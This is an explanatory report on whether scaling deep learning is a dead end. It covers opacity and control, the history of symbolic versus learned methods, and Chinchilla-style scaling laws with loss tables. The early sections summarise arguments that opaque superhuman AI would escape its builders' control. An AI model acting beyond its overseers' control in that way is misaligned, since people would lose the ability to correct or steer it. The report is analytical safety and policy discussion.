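# Is Scaling Deep Learning a Dead End? The Argument from Opacity and Control, and the Prospects of Other Methods

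## What does it mean to call scaling a dead end?

Deep learning is the method behind most well-known AI systems, from photo search to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers set up a large network of simple numerical units and adjust it, example by example, until it gives the right outputs, rather than writing instructions for the task. Since about 2012, most progress in AI has come from scaling this method, which means using larger networks, more training data and more computing power, with little change to the method itself. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has long held that clever new techniques matter little compared with computing power, data and length of training. *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (Infobae, 2026) quotes this view from a podcast appearance he made in February 2026.

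Several eminent researchers think scaling deep learning is a dead end. Yann LeCun, whose work on image recognition helped to found the field, gave The New York Times an interview in January 2026 that had the words "dead end" in its headline (NYU Courant, 2026). But critics mean different things by the phrase. Some mean that the systems will never be intelligent enough, while others expect them to become intelligent enough but doubt that anyone will be able to control them.

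### Networks, weights and symbols

A neural network consists of layers of units loosely modelled on brain cells. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a "weight", adds up the results and applies a fixed function f to the total. With inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, its output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ), which goes to units in the next layer. The weights start out random. In training, the network processes a batch of examples, and a program measures the error in the output, uses calculus to find the small change to each weight that would have reduced the error, makes those changes and moves on to the next batch. Nobody decides what any single weight is for. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, early layers in a network for images may come to detect edges and later ones faces, though no programmer wrote a rule for either.

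A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across much of the text people have put on the internet. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Much of the next stage, post-training, is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a person or an automatic check scores it, and the training program adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Automatic checks work well for mathematics and computer code because answers can be clearly right or wrong, as when a proof is either valid or invalid. Developers then usually freeze the weights and release the model.

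Language models grew quickly in the early years, from 1.5 billion weights in OpenAI's GPT-2 to 175 billion in its successor GPT-3, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the publication Transformer. More recently, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers, so the word "scaling" has become ambiguous. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic of neural networks for more than twenty years, complains in Infobae that no company merely enlarges its language models any more, whatever it tells the public. If scaling means only bigger pre-training runs, the claim that it is a dead end is easy to defend but doesn't matter much, since developers already use other methods as well. The claim worth arguing about is that training neural networks in roughly today's way, including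 with reinforcement learning, is a dead end even with ever more computing power and data.

Symbolic AI is the older rival to deep learning. Programmers write facts and rules in symbols that people can read, and the program draws conclusions from them by logic or by searching through possibilities. In the 1970s, for example, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. A person could read the program and find the rule that led to a diagnosis. But the rules left out whatever the doctors could not put into words, and such programs often failed on cases that no rule covered. "Neurosymbolic" systems combine symbolic AI with neural networks.

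### Two kinds of dead end

In this report, AI is "advanced" if it matches or exceeds human experts across most intellectual work. The *dead end in ability* is the claim that scaling will stop short of advanced AI. LeCun holds a version of this view. He told an audience in April 2026 that the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a policy research organisation, treat whether scaling will be enough as arguably the central disagreement in forecasts of AI. They ask whether more computing power and data will carry existing designs to "AGI", or whether someone will first have to invent a fundamentally new approach. They define AGI as systems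 that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

The claim that scaling is a *dead end in control* grants that scaling may produce advanced AI, but holds that people will not be able to understand or steer the result well enough to use it safely. The usual argument for this is that neural networks are opaque. Anyone with access to a network can inspect every weight, but there is no human-readable account of how the network arrives at its outputs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make this argument in *Why does gradient descent matter?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers write and understand the code that adjusts the weights, not the AI itself, and that people who don't know what is in the AI have much less power to shape what it does.

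Yudkowsky and Soares also make the second claim without the first. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they expect that whoever builds superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. This danger doesn't depend on a ceiling on ability, and a low ceiling would, if anything, reduce it.

Conversely, scaling could fail as a route to advanced AI without its opacity mattering much. In *Does current AI represent a dead end?*, Eerke Boiten argues as a software engineer that nobody should use present-day neural networks for serious purposes, but he makes an exception for weather forecasting, where people never expected certainty. If scaling only ever produced systems like that, each would be excellent at its own kind of forecast, but none could do most intellectual work. Their opacity would trouble hardly anyone, because people could check the forecasts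 against what happened.

The two claims depend on different evidence, and a fact about one is easily misused against the other. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture that many mathematicians regarded as the most important open problem in their field. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and it has passed several independent checks. No readable version exists. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Alpöge's own attempt at one passed 250,000 pages. The result is strong evidence against a low ceiling on ability but has little bearing on the question of control. It is also not quite an example of opacity in the sense above, because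 people cannot read the output, whereas opacity concerns the network that produced it. Mathematicians can still rely on the proof because Lean checks it, but there is no such checker for a decision about how to run a hospital.

Scaled systems might fall short of advanced AI but still be good enough at research to invent the method that gets there. Sarma and colleagues describe a strong form of scepticism that rules this out, holding that the missing breakthroughs need conceptual leaps that current systems cannot reliably make. If that is wrong, scaling could hit its limit and still lead to advanced AI through a method that scaled systems invent, and "dead end" would be a poor description of it.

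### The argument from opacity

The dead end in control is often part of a longer argument, whose conclusion is that other methods will or should take over. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. Scaled deep learning produces opaque systems.
2. Opacity makes those systems costly or impossible to control.
3. Some other method would produce more transparent systems.
4. Researchers could make that method capable enough.
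5. Developers would adopt it in time.

"Capable enough" means able to do the work people would otherwise use a scaled network for. "In time" means before opaque systems become so powerful or entrenched that a better method makes little difference.

Few critics defend every premise. Boiten argues at length for the first two but only expresses hope for the third and fourth, saying that hybrids of symbolic and neural methods "should be possible". Boiten doesn't address whether any company would switch. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the systems are opaque and that this makes them hard to control, but they conclude that the world should stop building towards superhuman AI. So the first two premises don't by themselves favour a different method. They equally support halting, or putting more effort into understanding existing networks.

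The conclusion itself comes in two forms, and they make very different demands. One is a prediction, that alternatives will win. Anyone who rests this on opacity needs all five premises, since the failure of any one breaks the chain. The arithmetic is unforgiving. Suppose a reader gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, granted the ones before it. The chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Even at 90 percent apiece it is only 59 percent. (Alternatives might of course win for some other reason, for instance because scaling stalls and a new method overtakes it. But then opacity has nothing to do with the outcome, and the prediction stands or falls with the dead end in ability.)

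The other form of the claim is a recommendation that people pursue alternatives, and it needs weaker premises. Opacity only has to carry a serious drawback or risk, even if control remains possible. Some transparent method must have a fair chance of working, but it would be worth having even if it matched scaled networks only where mistakes do the most harm. Adoption only has to be possible. Whether developers switch depends partly on people who read recommendations, including governments that can impose requirements on developers, so a pessimistic forecast of what companies will do if left alone may be a reason to recommend alternatives.

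Roughly, the recommendation holds if p × B is greater than C, where p is the chance that the work produces a usable and more transparent method, B is the value of having that method, and C is the cost of the work, including the value of whatever the same people would have achieved elsewhere. A programme with a one in twenty chance of success is therefore worth funding if success would be worth more than twenty times its cost.

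It also has to include harm, because some alternatives could be worse. Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind scientist, told the publication Transformer that LLMs absorb something close to ordinary human values from the text they train on, and that a system designed more like the brain "might be pretty dangerous". The recommendation to pursue alternatives is therefore too broad. The argument from opacity supports work only on methods that have a real prospect of being more transparent.

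People can also reach much the same advice without appealing to opacity. Sarma and colleagues list national investment in diverse approaches to AI among the policies that follow from the view that deep learning will hit fundamental limits. Because this view concerns what deep learning can do, someone who holds it may fund quite different research from someone who worries about control.

### How different must an alternative be?

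Proposals called "alternatives" range from modestly changing training to abandoning neural networks. Four critics' views illustrate this range.

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, would keep neural networks but have them adjust their weights throughout a system's working life, in response to the results of its own actions. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, would also keep the networks but use them to build a "Scientist AI", trained to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. LeCun wants a new architecture, in which a network reduces video, sound and other data to an abstract summary and predicts how an action would change it. The system can then use this "world model" for planning. Marcus goes furthest of the four, proposing to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) calls this combination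 the most promising path to systems that both recognise patterns and reason robustly.

None of them would abandon neural networks. Marcus says in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that deep learning is not dead and that LLMs are only one form of it. Sutton is not against scale itself, and his essay "The Bitter Lesson" is a favourite of people who believe in scaling. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that he objects to LLMs because they depend on a finite stock of human knowledge, whereas a system that learned from experience could keep growing. The company he has since co-founded aims to build a mind with a trillion weights, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

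This matters for the third premise, that another method would be more transparent. If networks are opaque because their knowledge lies in billions of learned weights, then a method that keeps the weights may well be opaque too. Its supporters can still argue that it would be easier to control, but they need a reason other than transparency. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, promises systems that are "controllable and safe", and the mechanism it describes is planning within guardrails. That might work even if nobody could interpret the network that makes the predictions.

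At the other extreme, under a loose enough definition, companies already sell the alternative. Marcus says that since late 2023 they have been wrapping their models in conventional software that manages permissions, tools, memory and the like, and he counts the combination as neurosymbolic. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming assistant, Claude Code, which ran to more than 500,000 lines. Infobae reports that researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4 percent of it was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. That figure is a share of the code, which doesn't include the model's weights, so it doesn't measure how much of the system's thinking comes from rules. By Marcus's definition, developers have already adopted an alternative, and the fifth premise is true. But the network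 inside the software is as hard to interpret as it was before. To address the concern about opacity, a change of method has to change the network itself or take the important decisions away from it.

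## Why did scaling beat hand-designed methods?

For several decades, most AI researchers tried to build whole systems out of rules, definitions and expert tips that people could read. These systems repeatedly lost to methods that started with less knowledge and used more computing power. Those defeats are the main historical reason to expect scaling to keep outperforming hand-designed methods.

### Knowledge written by hand

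In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a small neural network that learned from experience by adjusting the strengths of its connections. By 1971, as Transformer recounts, most of the field had turned to hand-coded rules instead.

A shortage of computing power was a big reason some early researchers gave up on neural networks. Marvin Minsky, who became a leading figure in symbolic AI, had once hoped that a big enough random network might learn to imagine things. He gave up partly because he thought it might take millions of artificial neurons, which he couldn't afford, according to an interview reprinted in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024). When Peter Norvig, later a director of research at Google, was a student in the 1980s, his group gave a network its first real problem, let it run for a night and a day without getting an answer,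 and went back to knowledge-based programs. Norvig thinks a modern computer would probably have needed five seconds.

Knowledge-based programs, or "expert systems", did useful work. From 1980 the Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to choose the components for each computer a customer ordered. XCON had about 2,500 rules. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98 percent, and it was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year. But its job was narrow, and engineers could explain how the parts fitted together. Medical knowledge is harder to put into rules, and the diagnostic programs of the 1970s were "brittle", meaning that they failed on cases their rules didn't cover. The obvious remedy was to give programs the common sense that people use in unfamiliar cases.

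Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984. It employed people to write down everyday facts and rules in a logical language, and Lenat predicted that the system would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. In *Obituary for Cyc*, Liu (2025) estimates that the project took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to produce about 30 million assertions, and concludes that it failed. That is about 15,000 assertions per person-year, and cheaper computers did little to raise that rate.

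Cyc was readable. In 2016 a company called Lucid was using it to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies, and MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the system should give doctors a clear chain of reasoning for each choice. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, still defends Cyc's aim, arguing that machines must somehow represent and reason about common sense, with or without Cyc. Even if he is right, people may not have to write that common sense down themselves.

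### Chess, speech, photographs and Go

A traditional chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and works back to the move with the best outcome against good play. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, recalls the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game and saw "brute force" win instead. Deep Blue also used a lot of human knowledge, since its designers tried to include every scoring term they could find in chess books. But it still relied on massive search, which those researchers had hoped such knowledge would make unnecessary.

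Speech recognition is a clearer case of computing power beating expertise. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, some entrants encoded what they knew about words, the sounds of language and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat a recording as the product of a sequence of unseen states and calculate which sequence most probably produced it. Sutton writes that these statistical methods won, and that deep learning later improved on them with even less built-in knowledge and far more data.

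The best evidence comes from labelling photographs, because the annual ImageNet competition, which began in 2010, gave every team the same test. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how programs trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and then labelled new ones. A program could give five labels for each photograph, and the usual measure counted an error if none was right. The 2010 winner used hand-designed image features and had an error rate of 28.2 percent.

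In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million weights, in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Its error rate was 16.4 percent, or 15.3 percent with extra training data, while the runner-up's was 26.2 percent. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards. By 2014 all the top teams relied heavily on similar networks, and the best error rate was 6.7 percent. By 2017 the best error rate was 2.25 percent, compared with roughly 5 percent for a trained person, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

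In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun because it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. This early objection from opacity was reasonable, but most of the field stopped caring about it as soon as the networks were much more accurate.

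Computers took longer to master Go than chess. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the game is so subtle that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for it. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, first learned from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended this method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a program called AlphaZero, which was given no knowledge of the games except their rules.

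AlphaZero's network takes a board position and produces two things: a probability p for each move, and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search then uses these to explore promising lines of play, and arrives at better-informed move probabilities, π. The program plays a whole game against itself this way and records the actual result, z. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

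l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises errors in predicting the game's result. The second trains the network's initial probability for each move to match the one produced by the search, and the third keeps the weights small. Better initial probabilities improve the next search, which gives the network better training targets.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero outplayed Stockfish, a champion chess program with a hand-made scoring formula. The fully trained version won 28 games of a 100-game match, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The match was not a clean comparison, because the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware and AlphaZero had already used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its practice games. But AlphaZero also beat a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40 on equal hardware,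 without using the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value, as AlphaGo Zero had.

### From word counts to GPT-3

In 1992 Peter Brown and colleagues published a language model that predicted each word from the two before it. They called the idea "almost moronic", in a passage that Liu reprints, and expected linguists' work on grammar and meaning to lead to better predictions soon. The models that eventually far outperformed theirs were large neural networks trained on much more text, with hardly any linguistics built in.

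Machine translation followed the same pattern. Researchers first wrote dictionaries and grammatical rules for each pair of languages. Later they fitted statistical models to large collections of translated documents, and in the 2010s they trained neural networks on such collections. Google researchers introduced a network design called the transformer in 2017 and first tested it on translation. A transformer's representation of each word can draw directly on other words in the passage, however far apart they are, and the network can process many words at once during training.

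OpenAI built GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the transformer. GPT-3 has about 117 times as many weights as GPT-2 but nearly the same design. This makes it the purest case of scaling in this history, since most earlier successes combined more computing power with a new method.

### What the Bitter Lesson says

Sutton published his essay in March 2019, shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-2. He argued mainly that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin. His reason was that computing power keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan as if the amount they have were fixed, so they build their own knowledge of the problem into their systems. This helps in the short term, but later it stops helping and can even get in the way, and the breakthrough comes from someone who used more computing power.

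Sutton says that two kinds of method, search and learning, seem to scale without limit. He also argues that the contents of minds are too complex for people to specify, so researchers should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries, and should build in only methods that can discover such things.

The essay doesn't mention language models, or claim that enlarging the best current method will be enough, or that neural networks are the final general method. Sutton calls deep learning only the "most recent step" in speech recognition. Language models fit his argument only in part. They use immense computing power, but they learn mostly from what people have written, and Sutton wants systems that can make their own discoveries rather than contain ours. He has since criticised language models on similar grounds.

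"General" in the essay also refers to the method, and a general method can produce a narrow system. For example, DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) is therefore consistent in accepting the Bitter Lesson while arguing that AI systems should specialise.

### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argues that people still design intelligence into AI, only in different places. AlexNet, for example, is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small pattern detectors at every point in an image. If it has learned to spot a cat's ear in one corner, it can spot one in another. People designed this ability in, so the network didn't have to learn it from examples. People also choose the layers and the training procedure, and they label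 the photographs. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to ignore this human work. He wants researchers to count everything a method uses, including the electricity and the billions of examples that a machine may need where a person needs a handful.

He is right about the facts. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* states that even a data set as large as ImageNet cannot fully specify the task, so the network also needs "lots of prior knowledge". Sutton grants that vision networks have convolution and some related assumptions built in.

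But it matters how the human work grows with the task. Convolution is one idea, and it helps with photographs of anything, whereas Cyc's staff had to write new assertions for each new topic. Silver and colleagues note that their type of network arguably suits Go better than chess, where pawns move in only one direction and the rules vary with position. The same network design and nearly the same settings still produced a superhuman player of both. Language models also do without most of the labelling that Brooks had in mind, because in pre-training the next word of the text serves as the label. (Brooks could answer that people wrote the text. So they did, but no AI company had to wait for them to write it.)

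Brooks's forecast about cost has held up less well. He thought that spending more and more on training was not a sustainable way to make progress. Seven years later, companies spend far more on it, and the systems have kept improving.

Some built-in knowledge remains useful as networks grow. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites work by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh on networks that predict the forces between atoms. Networks with the symmetries of physics built in kept their advantage over networks without them as both grew. This counts against Sutton, who lists symmetries among the things not to build in. A plausible explanation is that these symmetries have no exceptions. Rotating a molecule never changes its physics, but a chess grandmaster's maxim about king safety is sometimes wrong, and a program that can search or learn enough will find the exceptions.

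### How far the record reaches

Sutton chose famous examples whose outcomes were already known. He left out work such as payroll software, where written rules won long ago and few people now think of the result as AI. His examples also had stable conditions. The rules of chess don't change, and the ImageNet organisers drew the test photographs from the same kinds of source as the training ones. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) argues that the Bitter Lesson holds only in such settings, and that simple models with expert knowledge do better when conditions shift. This is too strong as a general rule, given how much varied and unfamiliar work language models now do, but it is a fair warning about fields where data are scarce and the past is a poor guide.

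Progress also depended on new ideas as well as more computing power. AlexNet used units with a simpler response function, which made similar networks train several times faster. It also used dropout, which randomly switches off half the units in some layers during training so that the network relies less on particular combinations of them. Russakovsky and colleagues tried to separate the effect of data from that of ideas in a harder task, finding every object in a picture. One team's 2013 method scored 22.6 percent on a standard measure of precision. Trained on the larger 2014 data set, the same method scored 26.3, and the team's new method scored 32.0. The extra data therefore added about four points, and the new ideas added nearly six. For language models, the new ideas included the transformer, training on people's ratings of answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable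 solutions. If researchers stopped finding such ideas, the past rate of progress would be a poor guide to the future rate.

Neural networks also used to do worse than other methods. Liu dates their two slumps to about 1965–1985 and 1990–2010. Anyone judging by track record in 1975 or 2000 would have dismissed them, even though the computers of the time were a large part of the problem. Methods that look weak now, including some from symbolic AI, may likewise be held back by today's computers. One symbolic technique, searching through legal moves, has already come back in AlphaZero, which combines it with a neural network. Handwritten knowledge is less likely to come back, because Cyc was short of human labour and forty years of cheaper computing did not make up for that.

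The record therefore strongly supports the claim that general methods using ever more computing power win, at least while that power keeps growing. Many cases fit this claim, and there is an economic reason to expect more. The narrower advice to scale whatever is currently winning has weaker support. In 2017 that advice would have favoured learning by self-play, which had just mastered Go, and Transformer describes Google as "all-in" on reinforcement learning before then. But the next great success came from OpenAI, which scaled up a network that imitated human text. GPT-3 is good evidence that scaling one design can greatly improve it, but it doesn't show how far that improvement can continue.

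The record also doesn't count against alternatives such as LeCun's world models and Sutton's continual learners, which would learn most of what they know and so could be the next general method to win. The record counts most heavily against systems whose knowledge people write by hand. Those systems are also the easiest for people to understand, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes a transparent method will be capable enough to replace scaled networks.

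## How do scaling laws work, and can the inputs keep growing?

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of its training data and the computing power used to train it. Researchers train many small models, fit a curve to the results and extend the curve to estimate the error of a larger model before building it.

This error is called the loss. A language model reads a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95. Researchers also quote perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example it would be 7, as if the model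 were guessing among seven equally likely tokens.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, working largely at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion weights on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise the main finding as a power law: if nothing else is in short supply, loss is proportional to X^−α, where X is the number of weights, the amount of data or the computing power. Each doubling of X therefore multiplies the loss by the same fraction, 2^−α.

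Each doubling of computing power multiplies the loss by a fraction close to one. Kaplan and colleagues put the exponent for computing power at about 0.05, so halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or roughly a million, times as much. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that the famous graphs in the Kaplan paper obscure this, because loss appears to fall steadily when both axes are logarithmic.

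A developer with more computing power also has to decide how to divide it between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best number of weights grows with computing power C as C^0.73, so a developer with ten times the computing power should train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3 reflects that advice, as it was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two per weight.

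Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned the 2020 study's finding in 2022. They trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and was trained on 20 tokens of text per weight. It outperformed DeepMind's own Gopher, which was four times as large and had used about as much computing power. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* finds that most of the disagreement arose because the 2020 study did not count the weights that turn tokens into numbers and used small models, where those weights are a large share of the total.

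### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results as

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is never wholly predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from finite data. A and B set the size of those two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how fast the terms shrink as N and D grow.

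The published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from the coloured dots on a graph and fitted the formula again for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Hoffmann's team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the hundreds of billions, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per weight, whereas the published ones implied about 70, which did not match the team's own advice.

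| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 |

To halve both of the terms that can shrink, a developer using the published exponents must increase the number of weights, N, by a factor of 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, and the amount of data, D, by a factor of 2^(1/0.28), or about 12. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the computing power must grow by about 90 times. The corrected exponents lower the factors to 7.3 for N and 6.7 for D, which still requires about 49 times the computing power. Halving the terms again would require another 49-fold increase.

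For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97, of which 1.82 is E. Only 0.16 is left to remove. Halving that would take perplexity from about 7.2 to 6.7. Whether this is a large improvement depends on what a model can do at 6.7 that it could not do at 7.2, which the formula does not predict.

A scaling law's predictions of loss are also less reliable than the word "law" suggests. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey which found that other researchers struggled to reproduce published scaling laws, and that laws fitted to small models were unreliable. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a newer one. Both fit a full grid of training runs almost perfectly, explaining 99.5 and 99.8 percent of the variation. But when they were fitted to a sparser set of runs and used to predict far beyond it, the Chinchilla formula's errors were about six times as large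 as the newer one's. Developers have to make a similar extrapolation when deciding whether to pay for a very large, expensive run.

### What a lower loss buys

The computer scientist Sara Hooker thinks the industry has put too much faith in these curves. Her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that they reliably predict only pre-training loss, while performance on actual tasks often improves irregularly. Her best-known evidence is a list of small models that outperform large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* adds that Hooker found the same trend across two years of entries to a public leaderboard. Hooker credits the trend to techniques that need little extra training computation, such as training on instructions, learning from a larger model's outputs,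 and step-by-step reasoning.

The examples show that the number of weights is a poor guide to ability, which the Chinchilla result already implied. Llama-3 8B had only about a twentieth of Falcon's weights, but it was trained on about four times as much text. Its training still took only about a fifth of the computing power, so Hooker is right that methods and data improved a great deal. But the larger Llama-3 models were better than the 8B model. Better methods reduce a model's error at every scale, and developers can still reduce it further by scaling up.

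Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two claims that people often conflate. The first is that error falls as a power law of computing power, which an experiment could refute. The second is that new abilities appear as error falls, which they consider unfalsifiable because nobody says which abilities will appear, or when. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, for example, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports that the company's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be.

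Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models in November 2026, as part of a proposal to limit progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December by publishing the losses of Anthropic's models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't capture anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. He listed the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The table gives a selection, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

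| Model | Loss, on the developer's own text | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

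Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different texts, so losses can be compared only within a company. The scores aren't fully comparable either, since Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in their public one. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

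Progress in pre-training has nevertheless sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies the economics of AI, suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during this period and loss per token depends on what counts as a token. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports this worry but doubts it. The figures for Anthropic's Claude models give some reason to agree with him, since their loss was flat from June 2024 to February 2025 and then fell from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.225 in November.

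Much larger training runs apparently did not cause the fall at Anthropic. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that set new records, each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³, so these models used at most about 170 times as many. By the corrected formula, that increase should lower Chinchilla's perplexity from 7.2 to about 6.6, which seems too small a change to explain the difference between a 2022 model and one that can do a day's work for a programmer. Most of the remaining improvement must have come from better algorithms, better data and reinforcement learning.

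That counts against the claim that scaling, in the strict sense of more inputs and little change in method, explains recent progress. But Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, 机器之心 reports, because finding better algorithms takes huge numbers of experiments, and because companies also use it to generate training data and run reinforcement learning. Some of the growth in computing power has moved from the single large training run to these other uses, which the Chinchilla formula doesn't cover.

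### Two newer ways to spend computing power

One of these is large-scale reinforcement learning, and the other is letting the finished model reason for longer, writing out intermediate steps and checking them before it answers. The two go together because models learn to use the extra time well largely through reinforcement learning.

The early gains were large. OpenAI's o1 had a capability score 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o's, with no change in loss. Going from o1 to o3 added another 6.5 points, and OpenAI said it had increased both training computation and reasoning time by another factor of ten for that step. Across the industry, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. The speedup began at about the time these methods arrived.

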